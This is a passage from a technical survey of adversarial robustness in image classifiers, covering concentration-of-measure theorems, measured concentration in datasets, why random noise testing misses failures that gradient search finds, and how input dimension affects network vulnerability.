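This covers spheres, cubes, Gaussian clouds and many other spaces, including any data whose n coordinates are statistically independent, for which changing on the order of √n coordinates is enough. The constants in this general result are worse than in the specialised theorems. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) extends Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's polynomial-time attack on data with independent coordinates to models whose error rate shrinks as fast as a fixed power of 1/n. The pixels of a photograph are far from independent, though, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

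*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) makes an assumption closer to real images, that a generator produces each image from a list of d random Gaussian numbers, as many image-generating networks do. It also assumes that the generator is smooth. For example, if the generator has Lipschitz constant L, changing the list by some distance changes the image by at most L times that distance. Concentration applies to the lists, and the generator's smoothness extends its consequences to the images. If no label takes up more than half of the data, more than 80% of images have a perturbation of size at most 2L that changes the classifier's answer.

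If images are scaled to a typical length of about √d and L = 1, a perturbation of size 2 is a fifth of an image's length when d is 100 and a fiftieth when d is 10,000. This fraction depends on d, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which the images vary, and not on the number of pixels.

The generator could have produced the perturbed images in this theorem, so the result does not depend on unnatural noise. The theorem covers every classifier, including people. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision withstands small perturbations, no smooth generator with a large d can describe natural images. The argument can therefore count against the assumptions about the data as easily as against the possibility of a robust classifier.

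### More pixels without more variety

Shafahi and colleagues themselves gave an example in which raising the input dimension does not make adversarial examples harder to avoid. They enlarged the MNIST images of handwritten digits, which are 28 by 28 pixels, by replacing every pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels. With b = 2, the input dimension rises from 784 to 3,136. Their theorem states that if every classifier of the original digits has adversarial examples within an l2 distance ε for some share of a class, then every classifier of the enlarged digits has them within bε for at least the same share, and vice versa. The l2 length of each image also grows by a factor of b, so the distance stays the same relative to the length of the image.

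The proof of the first half starts with any classifier of large images. Enlarging small images before passing them to it gives a classifier of small images, which by assumption is vulnerable within ε. Enlargement copies each change b² times, which turns a perturbation of size ε into one of size bε, so the large-image classifier must be vulnerable at that size. The proof of the second half starts with a classifier of small images and applies it to large images after shrinking them by averaging their blocks. Averaging turns a perturbation of size bε into one of size at most ε.

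The averaging step also works for ordinary high-resolution photographs, whose neighbouring pixels differ. Anyone with a robust classifier for small photographs can use it on large ones by shrinking them first. The combined classifier has the same accuracy and withstands l2 perturbations b times as long, or l-infinity perturbations of the same size. Higher resolution alone therefore cannot reduce the best robustness attainable at a given accuracy, relative to image length. A better classifier may exist, since this one ignores fine detail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that trained networks do become easier to fool at higher resolution, so the explanation probably lies in the networks or their training.

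The cube theorem does not contradict this, because it does not apply to the enlarged digits. They all lie in a 784-dimensional slice of the larger cube. The slice has no volume, so the density U is infinite.

Shafahi and colleagues suggest avoiding infinite densities by first adding a little random noise to every pixel, so that the data fill some volume. U is then finite but may still be enormous. With noise of up to 8 levels in either direction, the density can reach about 16ⁿ, and the bound would then be vacuous for any small perturbation.

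Shafahi and colleagues also compared two ten-class tasks with almost the same input dimension. The enlarged digits have 3,136 numbers per image and the CIFAR-10 photographs have 3,072, but networks were much easier to fool on the photographs, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this largely to the greater complexity of the photographs. The comparison fits that explanation, but photographs also differ from digits in other ways.

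### When robust classifiers can exist

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, showed what data must look like for a robust classifier to exist. Suppose a classifier has robust accuracy of at least 1 − δ against l2 perturbations of size ε, on data inside a ball of radius 1. Then, for at least one class, a fraction 1 − δ of its members must lie in a region whose volume is at most a constant times exp(−nε), where n is the input dimension.

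Safe inputs cannot lie within ε of the edge of their label's region, and in high dimensions nearly all of a region's volume is near its edge. If the region were a 3,072-dimensional ball and ε were 1% of its radius, the safe inputs would have to fit into 0.99³⁰⁷² of its volume, about 4 parts in 10¹⁴.

Pal and colleagues call such data "concentrated", which is easy to confuse with concentration of measure, the property that makes robustness impossible. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use a better term, "localised".

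Localisation alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, since two classes could occupy the same tiny region. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated. Suppose all but a share δ of each class lies in its own region, and at most a share γ of the class lies within 2ε of any other class's region. Then some classifier fails on at most a share δ + γ of inputs under perturbations of size ε. Roughly, it gives each region's label to every point within ε of that region. These enlarged regions do not overlap if the original regions are more than 2ε apart.

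One of their examples uses the same sphere as Shafahi and colleagues' theorem. Class 1 occupies a small cap of radius 0.1 around a point P, and class 2 is spread evenly over the rest. In high dimensions, spreading class 1 evenly over its cap would put nearly all of it at the rim, next to class 2. Pal and colleagues instead give it a density that rises steeply towards P, so that its members are equally likely to be at any distance from P between 0 and 0.1. A flat cut along the rim then separates the classes robustly. An attacker who can move an input by at most 0.01 can reach the boundary from only a tenth of class 1, and in high dimensions from almost none of class 2. The sphere theorem gives no bound here because the density at P is infinite.

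Pal and colleagues argue that natural images must be localised too, because people classify them robustly. Their theorem shows only that a robust classifier exists for well-separated data, so it does not contradict the findings that such a classifier is infeasible to learn.

### Measuring concentration in real datasets

Researchers can test whether geometry forces real models to fail near most inputs by looking for a counterexample, a set that contains, say, 1% of a dataset's images and lies far from most of the others. If such a set exists, a model could in principle make all its errors there, so a 1% error rate would not force errors to lie near most images.

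Gilmer and colleagues tried this on MNIST. They divided the images with a flat cut across the direction in which the digits vary most, leaving 1% of the images on one side. The average l2 distance from an image to that side was 6.59. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance from an image to the nearest error was only 1.3. For an adversarially trained network with a 1.4% error rate, it was an estimated 5.0. Therefore, no theorem that holds for every possible error set could explain the ordinary network's 1.3.

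Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) searched more systematically in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. They covered the densest groups of images with boxes, treated everything outside the boxes as the error set, and counted how many test images lay within the permitted l-infinity distance of that set. With enough boxes and data, the best such set provably approaches the best possible one. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, replaced the boxes with flat cuts and found error sets that grow much more slowly.

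| Dataset and l-infinity limit | Search | Share in error set | Share within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | boxes (2019) | 1.15% | 7.24% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | flat cuts (2021) | 1.25% | 1.75% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | boxes (2019) | 5.94% | 18.13% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | flat cuts (2021) | 5.22% | 6.28% |

On CIFAR-10, geometry would allow a model with an error rate of about 5% to have adversarial examples for only about 6% of images. A leading adversarially trained network of the time had them for 53%. Its error rate without any attack was also higher, at 12.7%, but this explains only part of the difference. When Mahloujifar and colleagues used their boxes to look for an error set of similar size, the set they found grew from 14% to 29%.

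A failure set can grow this slowly if, for example, a model fails only on the brightest 5% of photographs. A perturbation of at most 8 levels per pixel raises an image's average brightness by at most 8 levels, so it can push a photograph into the failure set only if its brightness was already within 8 levels of the cutoff.

Prescott and colleagues also tested their method on artificial Gaussian data in 784 dimensions, where theory gives the exact answer. A set containing half of the data should grow to 84.13%, and theirs grew to 84.18%. On real images, any slow-growing set is enough to show that concentration of measure does not force failures to lie near most inputs, even if the search missed a set that grows more slowly, as long as the test images represent the distribution. The figures are therefore good evidence that concentration of measure is not the main reason why image classifiers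 fail on these benchmarks.

These measurements are not evidence that anyone can train the 94% robust classifier, a hypothetical model that gives the true answer everywhere outside the error set. Both groups leave open whether any learning method could find it. They also count only errors relative to the true label of the perturbed image, so they don't measure how close the true classes are to each other. This hardly matters for changes of 8 levels, which rarely turn a cat into a truck, but it would matter for much larger changes.

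### How localised image classes are at higher resolution

Both groups worked with small images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues studied how the volume of an image class changes with resolution. They shrank each image in three collections to several sizes. The collections were of vegetable seeds (VegSeed), food (Food-30) and AI-generated pictures (ResynthDB). For each class, they found the smallest box that contains all its images and has sides along the directions in which the class varies. They then computed the exponent λ for which the box has volume exp(−λn). If λ stays above zero as n grows, the class is localised in Pal and colleagues' sense.

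| Average exponent λ | 32 by 32 | 48 by 48 | 64 by 64 | 96 by 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, single class | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| VegSeed, all classes together | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 2.31 |
| Food-30, single class | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| Food-30, all classes together | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB, single class | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |
| ResynthDB, all classes together | 1.17 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.46 |

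The exponent λ determines the length of a typical side of the box. For VegSeed, on a scale where the brightness range is 1, that length is about 0.45 when λ = 0.80 and about 0.05 when λ = 2.91. Volume would shrink exponentially with n even if λ were constant, and here λ also rises.

A class inside a box of volume exp(−λn) must reach a density of at least exp(λn). If γ is the mean squared change per coordinate, the term exp(−πε²) in the cube theorem equals exp(−πγn), so the theorem gives a useful bound only if πγ is larger than about λ. For VegSeed at 32 by 32 pixels, γ would have to exceed 0.25, a typical change of half the brightness range per coordinate. At 96 by 96, it would have to exceed 0.93, which is nearly the full range. Typical attacks in the same study needed a γ of 0.0001 or less, around two or three brightness levels, so the theorem, though true, gives no information at these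 image sizes.

The exact exponents deserve some caution. VegSeed has only 300 images per class, but each 96 by 96 colour image has 27,648 coordinates. With fewer images than coordinates, the box is flat in some directions and has zero volume. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore generated at least 30,000 versions of the images in each class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing them. They describe this as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of the class.

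At 32 by 32 pixels this gives roughly ten images per coordinate, but at 96 by 96 it can be barely more than one. Samples that small make the thinnest directions look thinner than they are, so part of the rise in λ may come from the method. A box around 300 photographs and their variants also leaves out seeds that nobody photographed, but it includes a lot of empty space between the images, which makes the measured volume too large. The cube theorem would apply to these images only if correcting the errors lowered λ from around 1 to below about 0.0003.

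The table also shows that most of the localisation is common to all the images in a collection. In ResynthDB at 96 by 96 pixels, λ is 2.70 for a single class and 2.46 for all classes together. Images of every kind occupy a tiny part of the cube, presumably because neighbouring pixels are so similar, but this does not make the classes far apart. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did not measure the separation between classes, which they consider generally intractable for real images. Robust classifiers could still be impossible for some of these tasks, for reasons that the concentration theorems do not capture.

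### What the theorems still establish

The theorems do apply to data that spread through a high-dimensional space. No architecture, training method or amount of data can produce a classifier that is robust on most of a cube's points against l2 perturbations of size 1, unless it gives nearly all of the cube a single label. A robustness guarantee for images therefore has to be limited to images, and a robust classifier has to exploit the fact that images fill so little of the input space.

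In these theorems, additional coordinates reduce the best attainable robustness if they add independent variation, as they do on the sphere or in Fawzi and colleagues' generator with a larger d. Duplicated pixels add none, and the extra pixels of a sharper photograph seem to add little. The claim that higher dimension limits the robustness of every possible classifier therefore has much better support for intrinsic dimension than for input dimension. Even where robust classifiers exist, training may fail to find them, and it may fail more badly when the input has more coordinates.

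## Why random testing misses failures that a search finds

A developer could test a model's robustness by adding random noise to some inputs and checking whether the answers change. In high dimensions, a model can pass this test even if it has a failure close to almost every input. Random noise hardly moves an input in any one chosen direction, which is again a result of concentration of measure.

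### A flat boundary and a random step

Suppose an input lies at an l2 distance of 0.5 from a flat decision boundary. An attacker who knows where the boundary is can reach it with a step of 0.5. A tester who doesn't know adds noise of length 5 in a random direction, but this changes the answer only if it moves the input at least 0.5 towards the boundary.

Random noise of length 5 spreads over all n dimensions, so it typically moves the input by about 5/√n along the one direction that leads to the boundary.

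| Input dimension | Typical movement along the line to the boundary | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 | 47% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 3,072 | 0.09 | 1 in 70 million |
| 150,528 | 0.013 | less than 1 in 10³³⁰ |

For a small colour image with 3,072 numbers, the tester would need about 220 million draws to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. With noise of length 2.5, still five times the length of the attacker's step, the chance of a failure on each draw falls to about 2 in 10²⁹.

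Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved a general bound. If a flat boundary lies at distance ε and the noise comes evenly from a ball of radius δ, the chance of crossing is at most

*½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).*

This falls exponentially with n for any fixed ε and δ. In the example, it gives 1 in 10 million, which is somewhat above the true value.

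### What a search uses and sampling ignores

A two-label classifier usually computes a score and picks the label based on whether the score is above a threshold. Random testing uses only the label, which stays the same until the input crosses the boundary. A search also uses the score, which changes with every step.

Near a flat boundary, the score rises fastest in one direction, called the gradient. In n dimensions, a step along the gradient changes the score about √n times as much as a random step of the same length, or about 55 times as much for 3,072 dimensions and 388 times for 150,528. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, can compute the gradient for all input coordinates at once, with about as much computation as a few runs of the network.

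An attacker who sees only the scores can estimate the gradient by changing one coordinate at a time. For the small colour image this takes 3,073 runs, while random testing takes 220 million. The number of runs grows in proportion to n for this search, but exponentially for random testing. Real networks are not linear, so attackers usually take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

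An attacker who sees only labels can do better than random noise by choosing sensible directions. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) attacked a well-known adversarially trained network for handwritten digits. For each test image, they moved all the other test images into the permitted ball around it and checked whether the network labelled any of the results differently. This reduced the network's accuracy to 90.6%, compared with 88.79% for the best attack at the time, which had full access to the network.

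### Twenty million tests without an error

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLUs each on 50 million points from their two-spheres task in 500 dimensions. The network made no errors on 10 million new random points from each sphere, but a search still found points that it misclassified.

Next they searched for errors using gradient steps, returning to the same sphere after every step so that the correct label could not change. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the search found errors an average of 0.18 away from those points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

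Gilmer and colleagues also trained networks on inputs with 10 to 100 dimensions, in steps of 10. At 100 dimensions, the search found errors at a distance of about 0.7. In lower dimensions, a search from 100 starting points found no errors after a certain stage of training, though they point out that errors could still exist.

For each sphere, ten million tests without an error show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3 in 10 million. This follows from the rule of three: if the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in N independent tests is (1 − p)ᴺ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/N.

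However, such a low error rate is weak evidence of robustness in 500 dimensions. Gilmer and colleagues' theorem implies that, at an error rate of exactly 3 in 10 million, a typical point would be at most about 0.22 from an error, even if the errors were arranged as favourably as possible. Ruling out errors at an average distance of 0.5 by random testing alone would take roughly 10²⁹ tests.

### A model that is wrong in every part

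Gilmer and colleagues also studied a simpler network whose errors can be worked out exactly. After a rotation of the input, it computes

*α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²*

and answers "inner sphere" if the total is below 1. On the inner sphere the squares add up to 1, so the total is a weighted average of the α's. On the outer sphere, whose radius is 1.3, it is 1.69 times such an average. The network is therefore right everywhere only if every α lies between 1/1.69, about 0.59, and 1.

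Suppose that 250 of the α's are 1.2 and the other 250 are 0.4, so that all 500 are wrong. A random point on the inner sphere has about half of its squared length in each group of coordinates, so the weighted total is about 0.8 and the answer is correct. An error requires at least 75% of the squared length to be in the first group, which is true of about 1 random point in 10¹⁷. Yet a typical point is only 0.26 away from an error. Random testing misses these errors because the wrong α's offset each other at almost all points, while a search finds the direction in which they stop doing so.

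Training produces networks like this. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the simple network on a million points, 325 of its 500 α's were outside the correct range. It made no errors on 20 million random points, and they estimated its error rate at about 10⁻²⁰. A figure in their paper gives 394 wrong values and a rate of 10⁻¹¹, but both rates are far too low to detect by sampling. With 50 million training points, all 500 values were correct and the network had no adversarial examples, so high dimension did not make the failures inevitable.

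### Two overlapping balls

Sutton and colleagues built a model in which a classifier is accurate and appears stable under random noise, yet is vulnerable to adversarial examples. Each of the two classes lies in a ball of radius 1, and the centres are 2ε apart. Each class's probability density is at most A times the density of a uniform distribution over its ball. The classifier divides the space with a hyperplane halfway between the centres.

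The balls overlap heavily when ε is small, but in high dimensions nearly all of each ball's volume lies close to the plane through its centre parallel to the cut. Almost every member of a class is therefore about ε from the cut, on the correct side. Sutton and colleagues proved four bounds:

- The classifier is correct with probability at least *1 − ½A(1 − ε²)^(n/2)*.
- A random input has an adversarial example within distance δ with probability at least *1 − ½A(1 − (δ − ε)²)^(n/2)*.
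- A random perturbation from a ball of radius δ causes an error with probability at most *A(1 − ε²/(1 + δ)²)^(n/2)*.
- If a perturbation pushes one input past the cut by more than γ, it also works on another random input of the same class with probability at least *(1 − A(1 − γ²/4)^(n/2))²*.

The table evaluates them for evenly filled balls (A = 1) with ε = 0.1, δ = 0.2 and γ = 0.2.

| Input dimension | Correct (at least) | Vulnerable (at least) | Random perturbation causes an error (at most) | Perturbation transfers (at least) |
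|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | 70% | 71% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 3.1% | 98.7% |
| 3,072 | 99.99999% | 99.99999% | 0.002% | 99.9999% |

The gradient of the usual training loss points toward the cut between the classes, so an attacker finds the best direction immediately. Better training would not remove this weakness, because the classes themselves are so close together. The model therefore explains how failures can stay hidden, but not why networks fail on classes that are further apart.

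How often random testing misses failures depends on the gap between typical inputs and the boundary. Sutton and colleagues also considered a single ball cut in half, with one class in each half. In dimension n, typical inputs then lie only about 1/√n from the cut, and the noise moves them towards or away from it by a similar amount. If the noise comes from a ball of radius 1, exactly a quarter of the perturbations cross the cut, whatever the dimension. A gap that stays fixed as the dimension grows makes the classifier more robust, but it makes the remaining failures harder to find by random testing.

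### Random noise against trained networks

To test this on real images, Sutton and colleagues trained a small network for each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. They attacked each correctly classified image by computing the gradient once and trying 256 step lengths along it, up to an l2 size of 5 with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. When an attack succeeded, they then tried 2,000 random perturbations of the same image, of up to 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the attack's size.

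Random perturbations the same size as the attack fooled the network on at most 0.26% of these test images for any pair of classes. The network counts as fooled on an image if any of the 2,000 perturbations changed the image's label. The table gives results for larger noise, including results on other datasets from the paper's 2024 revision.

| Dataset | Input dimension | Fooled by the attack | Of these, fooled by noise at 2 times | 5 times | 10 times |
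|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53% | 0.09% | 13% | 57% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 2,700 | 77% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 41% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 network | 150,528 | 94% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 network | 150,528 | 97% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

The figures for the first three datasets are medians over several pairs of classes. The low figures for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, fit the prediction that noise of a given relative size reveals less in higher dimensions. But the ImageNet networks also differ in design and training, so the comparison isn't controlled.

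The 41% for CIFAR-10 is far higher than a flat boundary at the distance the attack found would produce. As in the first example, the noise is ten times as long as the attack's perturbation, so each draw would have a 1 in 70 million chance of fooling the network, and 2,000 draws would fool it on only about 0.003% of images. Either the boundary curves towards the image or the attack overestimated the distance to it. An overestimate is likely, since the attack tried only one direction. If the true distance were 60% of the attack's estimate, a flat boundary would give about one failure in 2,000 draws.

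### What errors under noise reveal

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They argued that errors under random noise predict how close the nearest adversarial example is. They used Gaussian noise, which changes each coordinate independently with standard deviation σ. If a share μ of the noisy copies of an image get the wrong label and the boundary is flat, its distance from the image is

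*d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),*

where −Φ⁻¹(μ) is the number of standard deviations above which a share μ of a bell curve lies. For μ = 1% this is 2.33, so noise with σ = 0.1 implies an error at a distance of 0.23.

The input dimension determines how far the noise typically moves an input, although it does not appear in this formula. With σ = 0.1, a typical noisy copy is 0.17 from the original in three dimensions and 5.54 in 3,072. In 3,072 dimensions, the nearest error is about 24 times closer to the original than the noisy copies that reveal it.

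Both papers describe the same flat boundary. Sutton and colleagues keep the total length of the noise fixed as the input dimension n grows, so the noise in each coordinate shrinks and random draws stop finding the failures. Ford and colleagues start from noise strong enough to cause errors. To cause errors in 1% of draws, the noise has to be about √n/2.33 times as long as the smallest successful attack. That is 24 times as long for a CIFAR-10 image and 167 times for a 224 by 224 colour image, but Sutton and colleagues stopped at 10 times.

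We can apply Ford and colleagues' formula to one of Sutton and colleagues' images, a cat whose label their attack changed to "aeroplane" with a perturbation of size 1.94. Of the 2,000 random perturbations about ten times that size, 83 had the same effect. If the boundary were flat, the formula would put it 0.61 from the image, so a better attack might have needed a perturbation less than a third as large.

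Ford and colleagues compared the distances their formula predicted with the distances to the nearest errors that a multi-step search found for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For most images, the two were close. For one photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 got the label "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicted such an error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. When any wrong label counted, the search found an error at 0.024.

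Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to show that if a share μ of an image's noisy copies are misclassified, at least half of all the noisy copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of a misclassified point. This holds for every classifier, whatever the shape of its boundary, but it does not cover the original image, for which the evidence is experimental.

Errors under noise imply that there are failures near most noisy copies, but an absence of errors also does not show that there are none. Suppose 2,000 draws produce no errors. By the rule of three, the error rate is probably below 0.15%, which would put a flat boundary at least 3σ from the image. If the failures instead form a thin spike pointing at the image, they can be much closer. Ford and colleagues found one network, adversarially trained on handwritten digits, that withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary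 network but did no better under noise.

The two groups disagree about training on noisy images. Ford and colleagues found that it moderately improves robustness to attacks, while Sutton and colleagues found little benefit and a large loss of accuracy when the noise was strong. When Sutton and colleagues used their weakest noise, the average size of a successful attack on CIFAR-10 fell for all nine pairs of classes they reported. But their attack follows a single gradient direction, and training on noise may have made the networks' gradients point more directly at the boundary. If so, smaller attacks could have succeeded without the networks being any weaker.

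Sutton and colleagues argue that methods which use random noise to certify robustness need exponentially many samples. Finding a classifier's failures by sampling does need that many, but randomised smoothing avoids the problem by certifying a different classifier, which averages the original's answers over noisy copies of the input.

### Gaps between the training points

Ordinary training has the same weakness as random testing, because it lowers the average loss on sampled points. Gilmer and colleagues started their simple network with all 500 values correct and then trained it further. The average loss fell, but the worst-case loss rose rapidly, and after 1,000 steps the search could find errors again.

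Adversarial training searches for failures around each training example but leaves the space between examples unchecked. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell calculated how large that space is, assuming that the data lie on a k-dimensional surface inside a d-dimensional input space. A classifier that withstands perturbations of size ε must be correct everywhere within ε of the surface, a region they call a tube. Adversarial training at best makes it correct within ε of the training points.

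For a flat two-dimensional surface, their bound says that N balls fill at most a share

*2πε²N / (d · area)*

of the tube. One of their artificial datasets has two parallel squares, each 20 by 20, that lie 2 apart. With 225 training points per square, balls of radius 1 cover both squares completely. But they fill at most 35% of the tube when d is 10, 3.5% when d is 100 and 0.12% when d is 3,072. Filling the tube around one square in 3,072 dimensions would take at least 196,000 balls.

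The balls can cover the surface but miss most of the tube because nearly all of a high-dimensional tube's volume is close to its outer edge. A point there is almost 1 away from the surface, so it lies inside a ball only if a training point is almost directly beneath it.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell adversarially trained networks on the two squares with perturbations of size up to 1. They still easily found adversarial examples below that size, and needed smaller perturbations as d increased. Raising the total number of training points from 450 to 6,498 helped but did not solve the problem. With only 450 points, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, withstood the attacks they tried.

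The volume calculation shows that a classifier can be correct inside the balls and still be wrong elsewhere in the tube. It does not show that 450 points contain too little information. Accuracy outside the balls depends on how the classifier extends its answers beyond the training points, and nearest neighbours does this well for flat, evenly sampled surfaces.

There is some evidence that failures on more realistic images also lie mostly off the data surface. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) studied a controlled visual task with training that approximated unlimited data. Ordinary test errors were mostly close to the true boundary between the classes, but adversarial examples existed almost everywhere. When the search had to stay on the data surface, adversarial errors fell by 90%. Training with Gaussian noise, which thickens the surface, had a similar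 effect, in line with Ford and colleagues' more favourable view of noise. In the spheres task, by contrast, the search found errors on the data surface itself. Random testing could in principle find those errors with enough draws, but it could never find failures off the surface, because test inputs drawn from the data always lie on it.

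## How input size affects trained networks

Most trained networks become easier to fool as input dimension increases. A higher-resolution copy of a photograph need not be harder to classify robustly, though, since a classifier can always shrink it first. Explanations involve two other quantities that are easy to confuse with input dimension. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways the data vary. Internal dimension is the number of independent directions available in one of a network's hidden layers, which hold its intermediate results.

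### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted total of the n coordinates. Suppose an attacker may change each coordinate by at most ε. The best attack raises every coordinate with a positive weight by ε and lowers every coordinate with a negative weight by ε. The score then rises by

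*ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,*

where m is the average absolute weight. The perturbation's l-infinity size is ε for any n, but its effect grows in proportion to n if m stays the same. With 3,072 coordinates, changing each by one brightness level out of 255 moves the score as much as switching 12 average coordinates from black to white. With 150,528 coordinates, it is as much as switching 590.

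Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method, an attack that works on any network. It computes the gradient once and moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that increases the network's loss. With ε set to a quarter of the brightness range, the attack raised a linear classifier's error rate on handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. Changing each coordinate of a photograph by about one brightness level was enough to change the label assigned by GoogLeNet, a much larger network. They took the success of such a crude attack as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly.

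Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score of the unaltered image also grows with n, so the attacker's contribution need not grow relative to it. They enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, added a little noise and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took an l2 perturbation of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. At both sizes, the typical change per pixel was about 0.16 of the brightness range, although the input dimension was 51 times as large for the enlarged images.

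In one constructed task, a linear classifier has no adversarial examples in 10,000 dimensions. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and weights the right half evenly, so an attacker has to turn the whole right half grey.

Extra coordinates help the attacker when the positive and negative terms of the original score mostly cancel. The score then grows only like √n, while the change the attack can make grows in proportion to n and eventually exceeds it. If most of the terms have the same sign, as in the black-and-white task, the score also grows in proportion to n, and extra coordinates give the attacker no advantage.

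### Networks with random weights

Before training, a network's weights are random, so the terms do mostly cancel. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, pointed out that m also changes with n. Engineers usually draw the initial weights with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs per neuron, which keeps signals at a steady strength from layer to layer. A typical weight on the input is then about 1/√n, and an attack moves the score by about

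*ε · n · (1/√n) = ε√n.*

The effect therefore grows like √n, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth like n. Increasing the input from 3,072 to 150,528 coordinates multiplies the effect by 7 instead of the predicted 49.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same growth holds for deep ReLU networks at initialisation, almost regardless of their architecture. The proof assumes that

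- each ReLU switches off half of its inputs, independently of the weights;
- every weight has mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its neuron;
- weights in different layers are independent, and weights within a neuron are uncorrelated;
- all input coordinates have the same pattern of connections to the output, which is nearly true of convolutional networks.

The theorem does not cover networks with residual connections, which let signals skip layers, and averaging neighbouring values inside the network weakens the effect.

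The √n growth applies when the attacker can change each coordinate by up to a fixed amount. Under the same assumptions, the l2 length of the score's gradient does not depend on n, so a perturbation of fixed l2 length moves the score by the same amount at any input size.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, went further and proved that a small step really does change the answer. Their networks have a single output, whose sign is the label, and independent Gaussian weights without bias terms. For any fixed nonzero input, with probability at least 1 − δ, a step along the gradient flips the sign, and its length is at most

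*c · √(log(1/δ) / n)*

times the length of the input. The constant c grows exponentially with the number of layers.

In a network without bias terms, the output equals the dot product of the gradient and the input. The gradient of a random network points in a random direction, so only about 1/√n of the input's length lies along it, where n is the number of input coordinates, and that part determines the whole output. Removing it takes a step of about 1.8% of the input's length for 3,072 coordinates and 0.26% for 150,528, before applying the constant c. Most of the proof shows that the gradient hardly changes over that distance, so the network is almost linear there.

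The theorem requires a fixed depth and layers that do not differ too much in width. The narrowest layer must be wider than a certain power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that some limit on depth is necessary. If the number of layers grows like a suitable power of n, a random network computes an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples.

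*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) gives evidence that trained networks do not stay close to linear. If the linear explanation of adversarial examples were exactly right, an image and its adversarial example would lie in the same linear region of a ReLU network. In practice they lie in different regions, and lines in the attack's direction cross more regions than lines in random directions. But the number of regions crossed does not determine how much the slope changes between them. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average size of the gradient predicted the vulnerability of their trained CIFAR-10 networks almost perfectly, for attacks of up to 0.5% of the brightness range. A linear approximation therefore seems good enough at that scale, despite the changes in slope.

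### Training on enlarged and shrunken photographs

To test whether the √n growth persists after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels. At each size, they trained convolutional networks with similar structures and the same number of parameters. Accuracy without an attack was the same at every size. The sum of the gradient's absolute values, which determines the effect of an l-infinity attack, still grew in proportion to √n, and the networks for larger images were more vulnerable.

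Adversarial training weakened this growth and, when strong enough, removed it at about the point where accuracy began to fall. For a given accuracy, adversarially trained networks were about equally vulnerable at all four sizes. They behaved as if they first shrank the images back to 32 by 32, as the theorem about enlarged digits would allow an ideal classifier to do.

A second experiment used about 80,000 photographs in 12 classes, at 256 by 256 pixels and at smaller sizes. Vulnerability again rose with input dimension, but adversarial training balanced accuracy and robustness much better on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones. The extra pixels here held real detail that adversarial training could use.

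During ordinary training, the gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images, and the difference between the two widened like √n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training examples, a network may return to the gradients it had at initialisation. If so, training removes the effect of input size only near the training examples.

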